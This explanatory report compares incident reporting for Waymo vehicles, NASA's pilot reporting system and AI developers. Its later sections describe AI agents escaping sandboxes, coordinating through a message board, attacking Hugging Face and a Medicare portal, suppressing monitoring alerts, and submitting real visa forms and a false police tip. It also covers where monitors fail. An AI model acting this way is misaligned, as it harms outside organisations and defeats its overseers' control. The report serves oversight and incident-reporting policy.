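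Five of the 19 incidents came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district in writing that software updates were in place. The lawyers concluded that the updates were not working. That conclusion was premature, because Waymo did not finish installing the fix until the 17th and some of the cars may not have had it. The district also demanded that Waymo stop driving during school travel hours. Tanya Topka, who directed defect investigations at NHTSA, then asked Waymo whether it would comply, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall.

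Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The recall was mostly paperwork, since the cars already had the software update. The company refused to suspend service and said that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district recorded thousands of stop-arm violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers, as School Bus Fleet reported. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos, so a fair comparison would need to account for how often each encountered a stopped bus.

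The violations continued. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo with nobody inside stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a question to a human assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software fix could not have prevented this violation, because the human assistant made the mistake.

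By mid-January the district had counted 24 cases, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Another case followed on 25 March, and the investigators added it to their inquiry, Talk 1370 reported. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The new inquiry covered 2,895 vehicles.

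That is worse than Austin's figures suggest. At least 14 of the district's first 24 cases came before the fix was complete, so NHTSA probably knows of later incidents that are not on the district's list. The number is unclear because NHTSA's filing marks the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

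Waymo told reporters it had received no citations since March, which is weak evidence that the behaviour has stopped or nearly stopped. School buses mostly don't run in summer, and a car that passes one gets a ticket only if a camera records it and somebody acts on the recording. Waymo was in the best position to know how often its cars passed buses, but the most embarrassing evidence came from cameras it did not own.

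### NASA's reports from pilots

American aviation has long had a channel for reporting events that harm nobody. In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed on approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. United Airlines had earlier reported an incident that foreshadowed the crash, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) didn't know what to do with the information, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The FAA tried running a reporting programme itself for about a year, with little success. Pilots had good reason to keep quiet, because the FAA also punishes those who break the rules. In 1976 the FAA handed the job to NASA, which has no power over anyone's licence.

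The FAA still pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and NASA runs it. Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and ground staff can report anything they think is unsafe. The reporter's name and contact details go on a detachable strip at the top of the form, and NASA's analysts can call the reporter with questions until they return the strip. They then remove everything that could identify the person, send the strip back as proof of filing, and destroy the original report, according to Boldmethod, a site for pilots. The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2012) quoted the system's director, Linda Connell, as saying that it had never broken a reporter's confidentiality in a million reports.

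People who file reports also get some protection from punishment. FAA regulations, reproduced in slides by NASA (2016), forbid the agency to use these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the programme excludes. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it can still record the violation but will waive the penalty, provided the pilot broke the rule inadvertently, has no other violation in the previous five years, and sent NASA a report within ten days. NASA (2017) gives the two time limits. James Reason recommended similar limited protection.

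Pilots also file reports for reasons other than immunity. According to AOPA, about 42% of reports don't involve breaking a rule. The rest do, and many of the pilots who filed them would presumably have stayed silent without the waiver.

NASA received 94,302 reports in 2017, roughly ten times as many as NHTSA expects each year under an order backed by fines. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a great many people in aviation can report and almost anything counts, but they show that a voluntary system can attract many reports if people trust it. NASA cannot order anyone to act, so it sends alerts and notices to people who can correct the hazard. It issues about 120 to 160 a year, according to NASA (2021), or one for every 600 to 800 reports at the 2017 volume. It also publishes a newsletter and a searchable database of the anonymous reports. Connell's main example of a result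 was the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans nonessential conversation between pilots during take-off, landing and other busy stages of a flight. The FAA had to make that rule, but Connell said it came out of reports to NASA.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

A car crash is visible, has a date and a place, and usually involves a particular vehicle. The Order depends on these features. Anyone can tell whether an air bag went off, and the 30-second window settles whether the system was involved closely enough to count, without an argument about blame. But a child who takes a wrong dose may not fall ill until hours later, and her parents may blame the illness. A 30-second window can't be applied when ChatGPT encourages someone's delusions over several months, because there is no single moment to measure it from.

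Some failures by agents resemble crashes. If an agent logs into a system it had no permission to use, or moves money against instructions, the logs show when it happened and usually which model did it. A law could make such an event reportable without asking anyone to judge whether it was serious, just as a crash in which a car is towed away is reportable whatever the damage. The broad definition of "notice" would also work well for AI. Under a similar rule, Anthropic's reporting deadline in August 2025 would have run from the first user complaints about worse answers, rather than from when engineers confirmed the bugs weeks later. But the threshold for reporting would have to be much higher than for cars, because two hours per report is manageable at 9,574 reports a year but impossible for every complaint about a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

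A reporting law could improve on the Order by requiring developers to state how much people use each model. Developers know roughly how many conversations they handle, as Waymo knows its mileage. But a developer is in Waymo's position only when it runs the product itself, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. When a pharmacy builds a model into its own chatbot, the developer is more like a manufacturer that has sold a car, and may hear of a failure only if the pharmacy or a customer reports it.

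Independent witnesses are the hardest part of car crash reporting to reproduce for AI models. Other agencies exposed Cruise's omission of the dragging, and footage from a school district's cameras contradicted Waymo's assurance. Private conversations with a chatbot have no outside witness, and usually the only complete record belongs to the company whose product failed or the business that deployed it. If a developer left something comparable to the dragging out of a report, a regulator might have nothing to compare the report with, so NHTSA's argument against independent verification is much weaker for AI models than for cars.

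NASA's system would suit some people who see AI failures better than others. An ordinary user has no licence to lose, so immunity would not help them. A laboratory engineer mostly fears their employer, who could still dismiss them even if a government agency promised not to punish them. Removing the engineer's name may not hide their identity either, because perhaps a dozen people worked on the test, whereas thousands of pilots could have reported a confusing runway. The transcript that a developer needs to reproduce a flaw may also identify the person in it, so destroying the original, as NASA does, would protect reporters but lose the best evidence.

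Pharmacists, doctors and nurses are much more like pilots. They are licensed and numerous, and they increasingly check or rely on what a model has written. A pharmacist who approved the chatbot's 25 ml and caught the mistake an hour later has a strong reason to tell nobody, but every other pharmacy using the model would want to know about it.

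## What OpenAI staff saw before its agents attacked Hugging Face

About six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI staff saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The company didn't need a customer, outside tester or regulator to tell it something was wrong, but the news mostly failed to get from one group of employees to another.

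Nearly all public information about what the staff knew comes from the technical report OpenAI published in August. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also sent investigators to OpenAI, but mainly to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators did not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's planned remedies, and did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. So the only detailed account of the staff's mistakes comes from OpenAI itself. Much of that account is unflattering to the company, which makes it easier to believe, but it leaves out who told whom.

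The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to keep most of them from reaching one another or the internet. They could install software from Artifactory, a service that OpenAI ran internally, and most of the warning signs appeared there.

| Date | What people noticed | Who knew | How they treated it | Who did not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | An internal team | OpenAI has not said | Leaders of the July response |
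| 27 June | A scan of the internal network during a hacking test | On-call responders | No need to stop the test | Leaders of the July response, at least about the messages |
| 5 July | Intruders with administrator access to Artifactory | Responders and their leaders | A server to repair | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | An attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then everyone | An attack from an unknown source | OpenAI, about its own part in it |
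| 19 July | Unusual activity on internal accounts | OpenAI's responders | A test that had gone wrong | Hugging Face |

### Late May

On 12 May, an agent in training needed a file it could not get, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Other agents found the note and added their own. By 26 May, some agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time, the internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, as well as cases of unauthorized internet access.

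OpenAI has not said which team this was, what the team thought was happening or whether it reported what it saw. The team may have taken the behavior for another case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in a way its trainers did not intend. OpenAI deals with reward hacking constantly and patches most of the cases it finds, so its researchers might easily regard a new one as routine.

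It is also unclear whether the team knew that Hugging Face was already involved. On 26 May, agents found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had left publicly exposed, and used them to create a repository on the site. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), the agents hijacked user accounts and probed the site itself for vulnerabilities. OpenAI says this came from an unrelated research project and that it has no evidence of a connection with the July attack. Even so, a message to Hugging Face in May would have told its security staff, more than six weeks before the attack, that OpenAI's agents had been active on their site.

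The May sighting was probably the most valuable of the warnings, because these agents were still in training, which reinforces whatever behaviour earns a reward. The research model that later led the attack was being trained while agents could use the message board and reach the internet. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply as training went on. Leaving the problem alone may therefore have taught the model to look for other security holes, as well as leaving this one open.

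### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June a security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program checks machines on a network for open connections. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They also worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not need to stop.

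OpenAI gave no reason for this advice. The most likely reason is that ExploitGym asks models to hack, so signs of hacking during the test look normal. That would justify ignoring a port sweep on its own, but the responders had also learned that agents meant to work separately were passing messages, which nothing in the test called for.

The June responders also seem to have missed the most serious part of the incident. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before and created accounts for themselves there, but responders discovered this only on 5 July. If they had found the accounts in June, they might well have given different advice.

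The word "advised" suggests that somebody else, presumably the researchers running the test, made the decision. If so, the researchers would have relied on the responders' judgement, while the responders may have felt that stopping another team's experiment was not up to them.

Stopping that one run would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from runs that began after OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory. But stopping it would have helped if that had led someone to ask why agents in separate sandboxes were cooperating, and whether agents in other runs were doing the same.

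### A server to repair

The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found the unauthorised accounts and scripts. They opened a security incident, took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By the next day, a rebuilt version was running without the weakness that had given agents administrator access, and OpenAI had reported the weakness to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

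This was quick and competent work on a compromised server. But OpenAI admits that the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

That admission covers two failures. The first was that the people in charge had not heard about the message board, although on-call staff had established eight days earlier that it existed and another team had seen it in May. The second was a failure to understand what the agents' communication meant, which better reporting might not have fixed. Someone who had heard only that agents were leaving notes in a software library could reasonably have thought it harmless, or even funny.

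JFrog learned of the software weakness from OpenAI within about a day, but after about 40 days OpenAI's own incident leaders had still not been told that the agents were cooperating, though other staff knew. Security staff have long practice in reporting software weaknesses, and it is obvious whom to tell. There was no such practice for reporting agents that leave one another notes, and OpenAI says that new kinds of agent behaviour do not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incident.

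Barry Turner would have recognised the broken server as a decoy problem, because repairing it did nothing about the agents' tendency to look for another way out. The rebuild also happened to wipe the message board, which removed the clearest sign that the agents had been cooperating. On 6 July the new server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. Anyone reading that record could have correctly concluded either that the repair was working or that agents were still trying to get out. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, at most about a day after the cybersecurity tests had resumed.

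Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In a shorter post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it said they "should have". But the shorter post, which more people will have read, mentions only the May sighting, not the alert of 27 June. The response to that alert is harder to excuse, because staff investigated it, found the message board and let the test continue. In both accounts, OpenAI said it was still reviewing how its staff had responded.

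### What Hugging Face knew

The agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's production systems early on 11 July and continued their attack until 13 July. According to METR, roughly 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the new message board between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI had the evidence throughout, but none of its staff had read it.

Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data had been affected. Hugging Face knew what had happened but not who had done it, and OpenAI did not know that the agents' transcripts it held had anything to do with Hugging Face.

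On 19 July, the security tool detected unusual activity on accounts connected with Artifactory. Agents were now breaking into OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. The alert finally led OpenAI to discover that its agents had carried out that attack. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone that weekend, the company might have taken much longer to find out.

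On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because of the attack. It had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server while investigating, but OpenAI has not said when. If it was before the 17th, the two companies could have linked the attack to OpenAI in their first conversation, though OpenAI, speaking as a worried customer, had no obvious reason to mention its internal servers.

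OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, ten days after the first theft of secrets. OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity. That is a fair description of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had found and stopped the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI also described the test environment as "highly isolated" and did not mention that agents had reached the internet in May, though it did call its findings preliminary. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI staff spoke about the events in May at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. The technical report followed three weeks later.

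### New rules for stopping a run

In August OpenAI promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, who must respond and who can stop a test. Much of this was still in development.

Escalation triggers will specify which kinds of behaviour staff have to pass on and the response each requires. They include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, either of which would have covered what the internal team saw in May. With such a list, the person who notices something no longer has to understand why it matters. In May, anyone at OpenAI could have seen that the agents were not supposed to be exchanging notes, even though probably nobody there could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face from a note about a missing file.

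OpenAI will also specify which teams must take part in a response, and who has the right to pause a run, isolate a system, notify other companies and approve a restart. The last of these may turn out to be the most important. On 7 July the known weakness was gone, so from a security engineer's point of view the tests could resume. A researcher who studied the models' behaviour and knew about the message board might have wanted to find out first why the agents had been so persistent.

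OpenAI uses software to read a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before acting. OpenAI wants the software to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

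In June, the on-call staff seem to have asked whether what they had found was serious enough to justify stopping the test. Under the new rule, a test would pause by default unless they could show that the problem was not real. The rule's weak point is the word "false", because somebody could have argued on 27 June that the alert was false on the ground that the test was meant to involve hacking. The rule works only if staff cannot use the aggressive nature of a task as a reason to dismiss unauthorised behaviour.

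The alert of 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 secrets in one of OpenAI's stores and took full control of an underlying machine. A pause within 30 minutes of the alert would have prevented both. However, the alert came from the ordinary security tool, and OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule only for its chain-of-thought monitors. It would be sensible to apply the rule to alerts from the security tool too.

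At 12:03 UTC, it was just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The 27 June alert came on a Saturday, and the 5 July alert came on the Sunday of the Independence Day weekend. OpenAI does not say that the weekends mattered, and three dates are weak evidence that they did. But a test can run all weekend while the people who understand it are at home. An on-call engineer needs both permission to stop such a test without first finding its owner and the technical means to do so. OpenAI is developing tools that would let responders halt every run of a given test at once.

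### Would the present monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

There are good reasons to believe this. The agents were often explicit about what they were doing. One reasoned, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." A monitor that reads such text should be able to flag it, and the text is much easier to interpret than a port sweep. Agents reached the internet about 76 hours before they first obtained secrets from Hugging Face, and they set up the new message board about 60 hours before. A monitor that missed the first two days of activity after agents reached the internet could still have given a day's warning. OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its training runs and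 on most of its internal coding agents, but had not run them on these tests.

OpenAI tested its monitors on an attack it had already studied. During the investigation, it improved their ability to catch the kinds of behaviour involved in the attack. It did not say how much of that tuning is in its current system, or how well the monitors would have done without the tuning. A monitor that detects July's attack after its designers have read the transcripts may still miss the next attack, which will probably look different.

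OpenAI also gave no figure for false alarms. METR reports that the tests that began on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000, and the monitor wrongly sent a severe alert about one in 1,000, staff would get 30 false alarms and spend 15 hours checking them at half an hour each. If it was wrong about one in 100, they would get 300 false alarms and need 150 hours, and some harmless tests would have to pause because nobody could clear them in time. Researchers would soon ask for a less sensitive monitor. OpenAI wants to cover every run in which a model can use tools, so even a very low error rate could produce many false alarms.

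An agent might also interfere with the monitoring. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI's August claim depends on the monitor staying on.

The larger problem with the claim is that OpenAI already had more than a day's warning. It had six days from the compromised server, 14 from the port sweep, and more than six weeks from the sighting in May. Before any additional alarm in July, OpenAI had already investigated one and let the test continue. Better monitoring would have helped mainly if the new rules for pausing had also been in force.

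### How many such alerts were harmless?

OpenAI has not published how many alerts its responders handled in May and June, or how many turned out to be real problems. Charles Perrow's warning about memos found after a disaster also applies to these signals. A responder who sees a port sweep from a hacking test every week, and has never known one to matter, will not be alarmed by the next one.

That is a better excuse for the response to the alert than for the response to the investigation. To judge the advice of 27 June, it would help to know how often responders had previously found agents communicating across separate sandboxes and using an internal service to get around the network. This must have been much rarer than a port sweep. It may never have happened before, in which case there were no earlier harmless cases to reassure anyone.

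The number also matters less when a pause is cheap compared with a breach. Suppose, using invented figures, that pausing a test costs $100,000 in lost time, that a breach of another company costs $20 million, and that the pause would prevent the breach. If only one finding in 100 would lead to a breach, each pause prevents $200,000 in losses on average, twice what it costs. Staff should then pause, even though 99 of 100 pauses would prevent nothing. A researcher who bears the cost of every pause but would not pay for the breach has less incentive to do so, which is a reason to write the rule down in advance.

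To find out how much of this is hindsight, OpenAI could take 50 old alerts, including the one from 27 June, remove the dates and any sign of the outcome, and ask experienced outside responders which tests they would have stopped. If most of them would have stopped the June test but only a few of the other tests, OpenAI's staff made an avoidable mistake. If they would have stopped none of the tests, or nearly all of them, the alert did not stand out at the time. OpenAI could test the monitor in a similar way on transcripts from months when nothing went wrong.

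### California's allegations

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, Boone reported. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

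The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. The difference is whether staff knew what the signs meant and carried on anyway. OpenAI's own account suggests that the incident leaders missed the signs in July. In that account, the on-call staff in June fall somewhere in between, because they found the message board but may not have understood the danger.

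The state also says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. But according to the technical report, OpenAI received its own alert on 19 July and contacted Hugging Face on the 20th. The technical report is more damaging to OpenAI, because it shows that some staff knew in May that agents were breaking out of their restrictions.

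The complaint also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, staff may have grown used to such events. That would help explain the June advice, but it would also make the lack of clear rules harder to defend. The complaint doesn't say how many of these incidents staff recognised at the time, and OpenAI may have found many of them only later, when it reviewed its records.

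OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri pointed to OpenAI's published reports and strengthened safeguards, and said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general.

The state disputes this. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to people outside the company. Messages to outsiders would not show whom the internal team told in May, or what the on-call staff wrote on 27 June. If the lawsuit goes ahead, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over its internal messages from those weeks.

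## Failures found months later in developers' own records

A security alert led OpenAI to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Other failures set off no alert, and although the developers had complete transcripts, weeks or months passed before anyone looked at them.

### Visa applications and a homicide tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions during tests and internal work. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts these actions into four groups: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to get past the limits of its web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic did not name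 any of the organisations, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

In one test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and the other 19 to August.

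The application in May did no damage, and its transcript would have shown how the model got from the practice form to the real one. If somebody had read the transcript in June, Anthropic could have cut off the test's access to the live site and prevented the 19 applications in August.

The false tip came from a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had told to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send the Philadelphia police information about unsolved killings, and filled in the form as if it were a possible witness. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, which included "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page described no suspect. Anthropic had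 instructed Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden submitting forms.

The police also had a record of the tip. Their website had marked it as spam, so it never reached the centre that vets tips, and they found it only after Anthropic told them where to look, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic and the police had each held a copy of the false statement for more than two months without knowing what it was.

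Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, shut down the testing process that had produced it, told the police on 7 October and met them the next day. The police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The department added that its own safeguards had limited the impact but did not make it less serious that an AI system had posed as someone with knowledge of a homicide.

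The criticism is fair, although Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the notification. The other nine days are also hard to excuse. Anthropic presumably didn't know that the tip had gone to spam, so detectives might have been following a false lead, and a phone call could have stopped them.

Anthropic describes most of these actions as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. The company is changing its training to make this less likely. It has also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The White House responded by demanding that developers report incidents (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

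### How a model searches 481 million transcripts

Developers have too many transcripts for people to read, so they use other models to search them. Staff first decide which transcripts to include. A simple filter then discards most of them, a language model reads the rest against a description of what to look for, and people check what it reports. A failure can be missed at any step.

Anthropic's first big search, in July 2026, covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. But the search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August, while gathering records for the evaluator METR, and found a fourth break-in among them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried it out in January.

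Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from reinforcement learning and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude read the flagged transcripts, which would have taken one person about 380 working years at five minutes each.

The second search found the four known break-ins again and nothing else as severe. This is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to show that the search rarely misses one. A search that misses 30% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ = 0.24). The four also resembled one another, since they all occurred in tests built by the same outside company. Anthropic could learn more by planting several hundred invented failures of different kinds among the transcripts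 and counting how many the search finds.

The first stage also discarded about 472 million transcripts that Claude never read. Staff could check a random sample of those, but finding rare failures would require a very large sample. If they read 100,000 and found no failures, they could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 3 in 100,000. The discarded transcripts could still contain up to about 14,000 failures.

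#### What to tell the model to look for

A search for hacking would probably have missed the homicide tip, because the agent opened a public web page, filled in a form and submitted it, which is close to the task it was given in the test. A search for broken rules might also have missed it, because Anthropic's instructions did not forbid submitting forms. A better search would have covered anything the agent did to a real person or organisation that had not agreed to take part in the test. That would include the tip, the visa applications and the break-ins. It would also return a lot of harmless activity, so the searching model would need examples of what matters, such as a false statement to an official or an application in someone's name.

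It is unclear whether the transcript of the tip was among the 481 million. If it was, Anthropic's statement that it had found nothing else as severe could still be correct, since the company regards the behaviour it disclosed in October as much less serious than the break-ins. But readers of that statement in September might easily have thought the search had ruled out more than it had.

The searching model also needs to be told what the agent was allowed to do. A transcript of an agent submitting a visa form looks like a success unless the reader knows that the form was supposed to be a practice copy. For the pharmacy chatbot, the searching model would need the photographed label as well as the conversation.

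#### When the transcript misleads the reader

An agent's written reasoning can mislead a model that searches it. In one of the break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic had told Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but this was wrong because of a configuration error. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real.

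Anthropic later tested new monitors on the transcripts. These monitors check an agent's chain of thought after a run for sabotage and extreme recklessness. They caught the other incidents but missed this one, because the agent's reasoning led the monitor to classify the incident as harmless. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, catch these behaviours reliably.

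People at Anthropic had made much the same mistake. Their July report described the break-ins as closer to operational failures and accepted that Claude had believed its targets were simulated. In September, after a longer analysis of a transcript that had been available all along, the company concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief. It also concluded that it should not have based such strong claims on what the model had written about itself.

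In one experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the agent's tool results one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. As a partial remedy, a search could have one model read only the agent's actions and their results and another read the full transcript, and a person could review the cases where their findings differ.

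Developers can find old failures more easily in test transcripts than in customer conversations. Test transcripts rarely contain anyone's private conversations, and a developer can keep them for as long as it likes. Anthropic was able to discover in August a break-in that happened in January because the record still existed. Many customer conversations would have been deleted by then, and privacy rules would have limited who could read the rest.

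### An email about Medicare

In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI was training the model for internal use, without the safeguards it puts on public products. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models had accessed several Australian government websites in unauthorised ways and that it should have responded better.

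OpenAI learned of the breach only after the attack on Hugging Face, then waited a month before telling the Australian government. It emailed a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not hear about the breach until September. Australians learned of it on 23 September from a speech by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese at the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). OpenAI apologised five days later.

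A general inbox is a poor place for such a message, because the staff who read it deal with questions from the public and could reasonably mistake an email about a rogue AI agent for a hoax. OpenAI had been much quicker to report the weakness in Artifactory to the software's maker in July. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had to tell the victim about its own intrusion.

OpenAI has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation, which is probably the most useful lesson of the case. The Australian agency needed the name of the affected website and the date so that it could check its own logs while it still had them. It could have done this without knowing why the model had behaved as it did. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before Australian lawmakers and conceded that the company had botched its handling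 of the breach (The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026)). Albanese said that OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach became public.

Less information is available about Google's Gemini, which hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only because *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. They do not say when the hacking happened, who noticed it or when the three companies found out. Because the laboratory ran the test, the laboratory may have had the record before Google did.

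### Three delays

Hoefer points out that the Philadelphia case involves several time intervals. Separating them shows that the developers were slow at different stages. The table includes the January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6. Where a source gives only a month, the figures are ranges.

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to telling those affected | Detection to telling the public |
|---|---|---|---|
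| Visa application, May | At most about five months; detection date unclear | Unclear; officials heard in early October | Unclear; public on 9 October |
| Visa applications, August | At most about two months; detection date unclear | Unclear; officials heard in early October | Unclear; public on 9 October |
| Homicide tip, 18 July | 72 days | 9 days | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 break-in, January | About seven months | Unclear; before 9 September or on that day | One to six weeks |
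| Medicare portal, June | Probably one to three months | About a month | Probably one to two months; the prime minister announced it |
| Gemini test | Unclear | Unclear | Nearly two months, if Google knew from the start of that period |

The Medicare ranges rely on an inferred detection date. If Services Australia heard about the breach in the first three weeks of September, and OpenAI had waited a month to report it, OpenAI must have discovered it in August. A confirmed date would narrow both ranges.

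Anthropic was slow to find the tip but reported it fairly quickly once it had. OpenAI may have taken just as long to discover the Medicare breach, and then took another month to report it. Anthropic mainly needed to read its transcripts sooner, while OpenAI also needed a rule about whom to tell and when. Google has not published enough dates to tell which of these it needs.

The delay in telling the public is usually the easiest to measure and the least important for safety. Most people could have done nothing about a visa application, but the State Department could have deleted it, and other developers could have checked whether their own agents were filling in real forms. A private warning in June would have helped them more than a public report in October.

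### Six and 12 business days

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to Fortune. It also set itself disclosure targets of six and 12 business days, though how demanding they are depends on when the count starts.

The targets are fairly strict if the count starts when staff first detect a problem. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police seven business days after finding the tip, which would have missed a six-day target by one day. It told the public after nine, which would have met a 12-day target comfortably. OpenAI said nothing about Medicare for a month and would have missed both targets.

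If the deadline is counted from when a company confirms what happened, the same month could be acceptable. OpenAI was waiting for its internal investigation to finish, and a deadline counted from the end of an investigation gives a company no reason to finish it quickly. The broad definition of "notice" in the American rules on car crashes avoids this problem.

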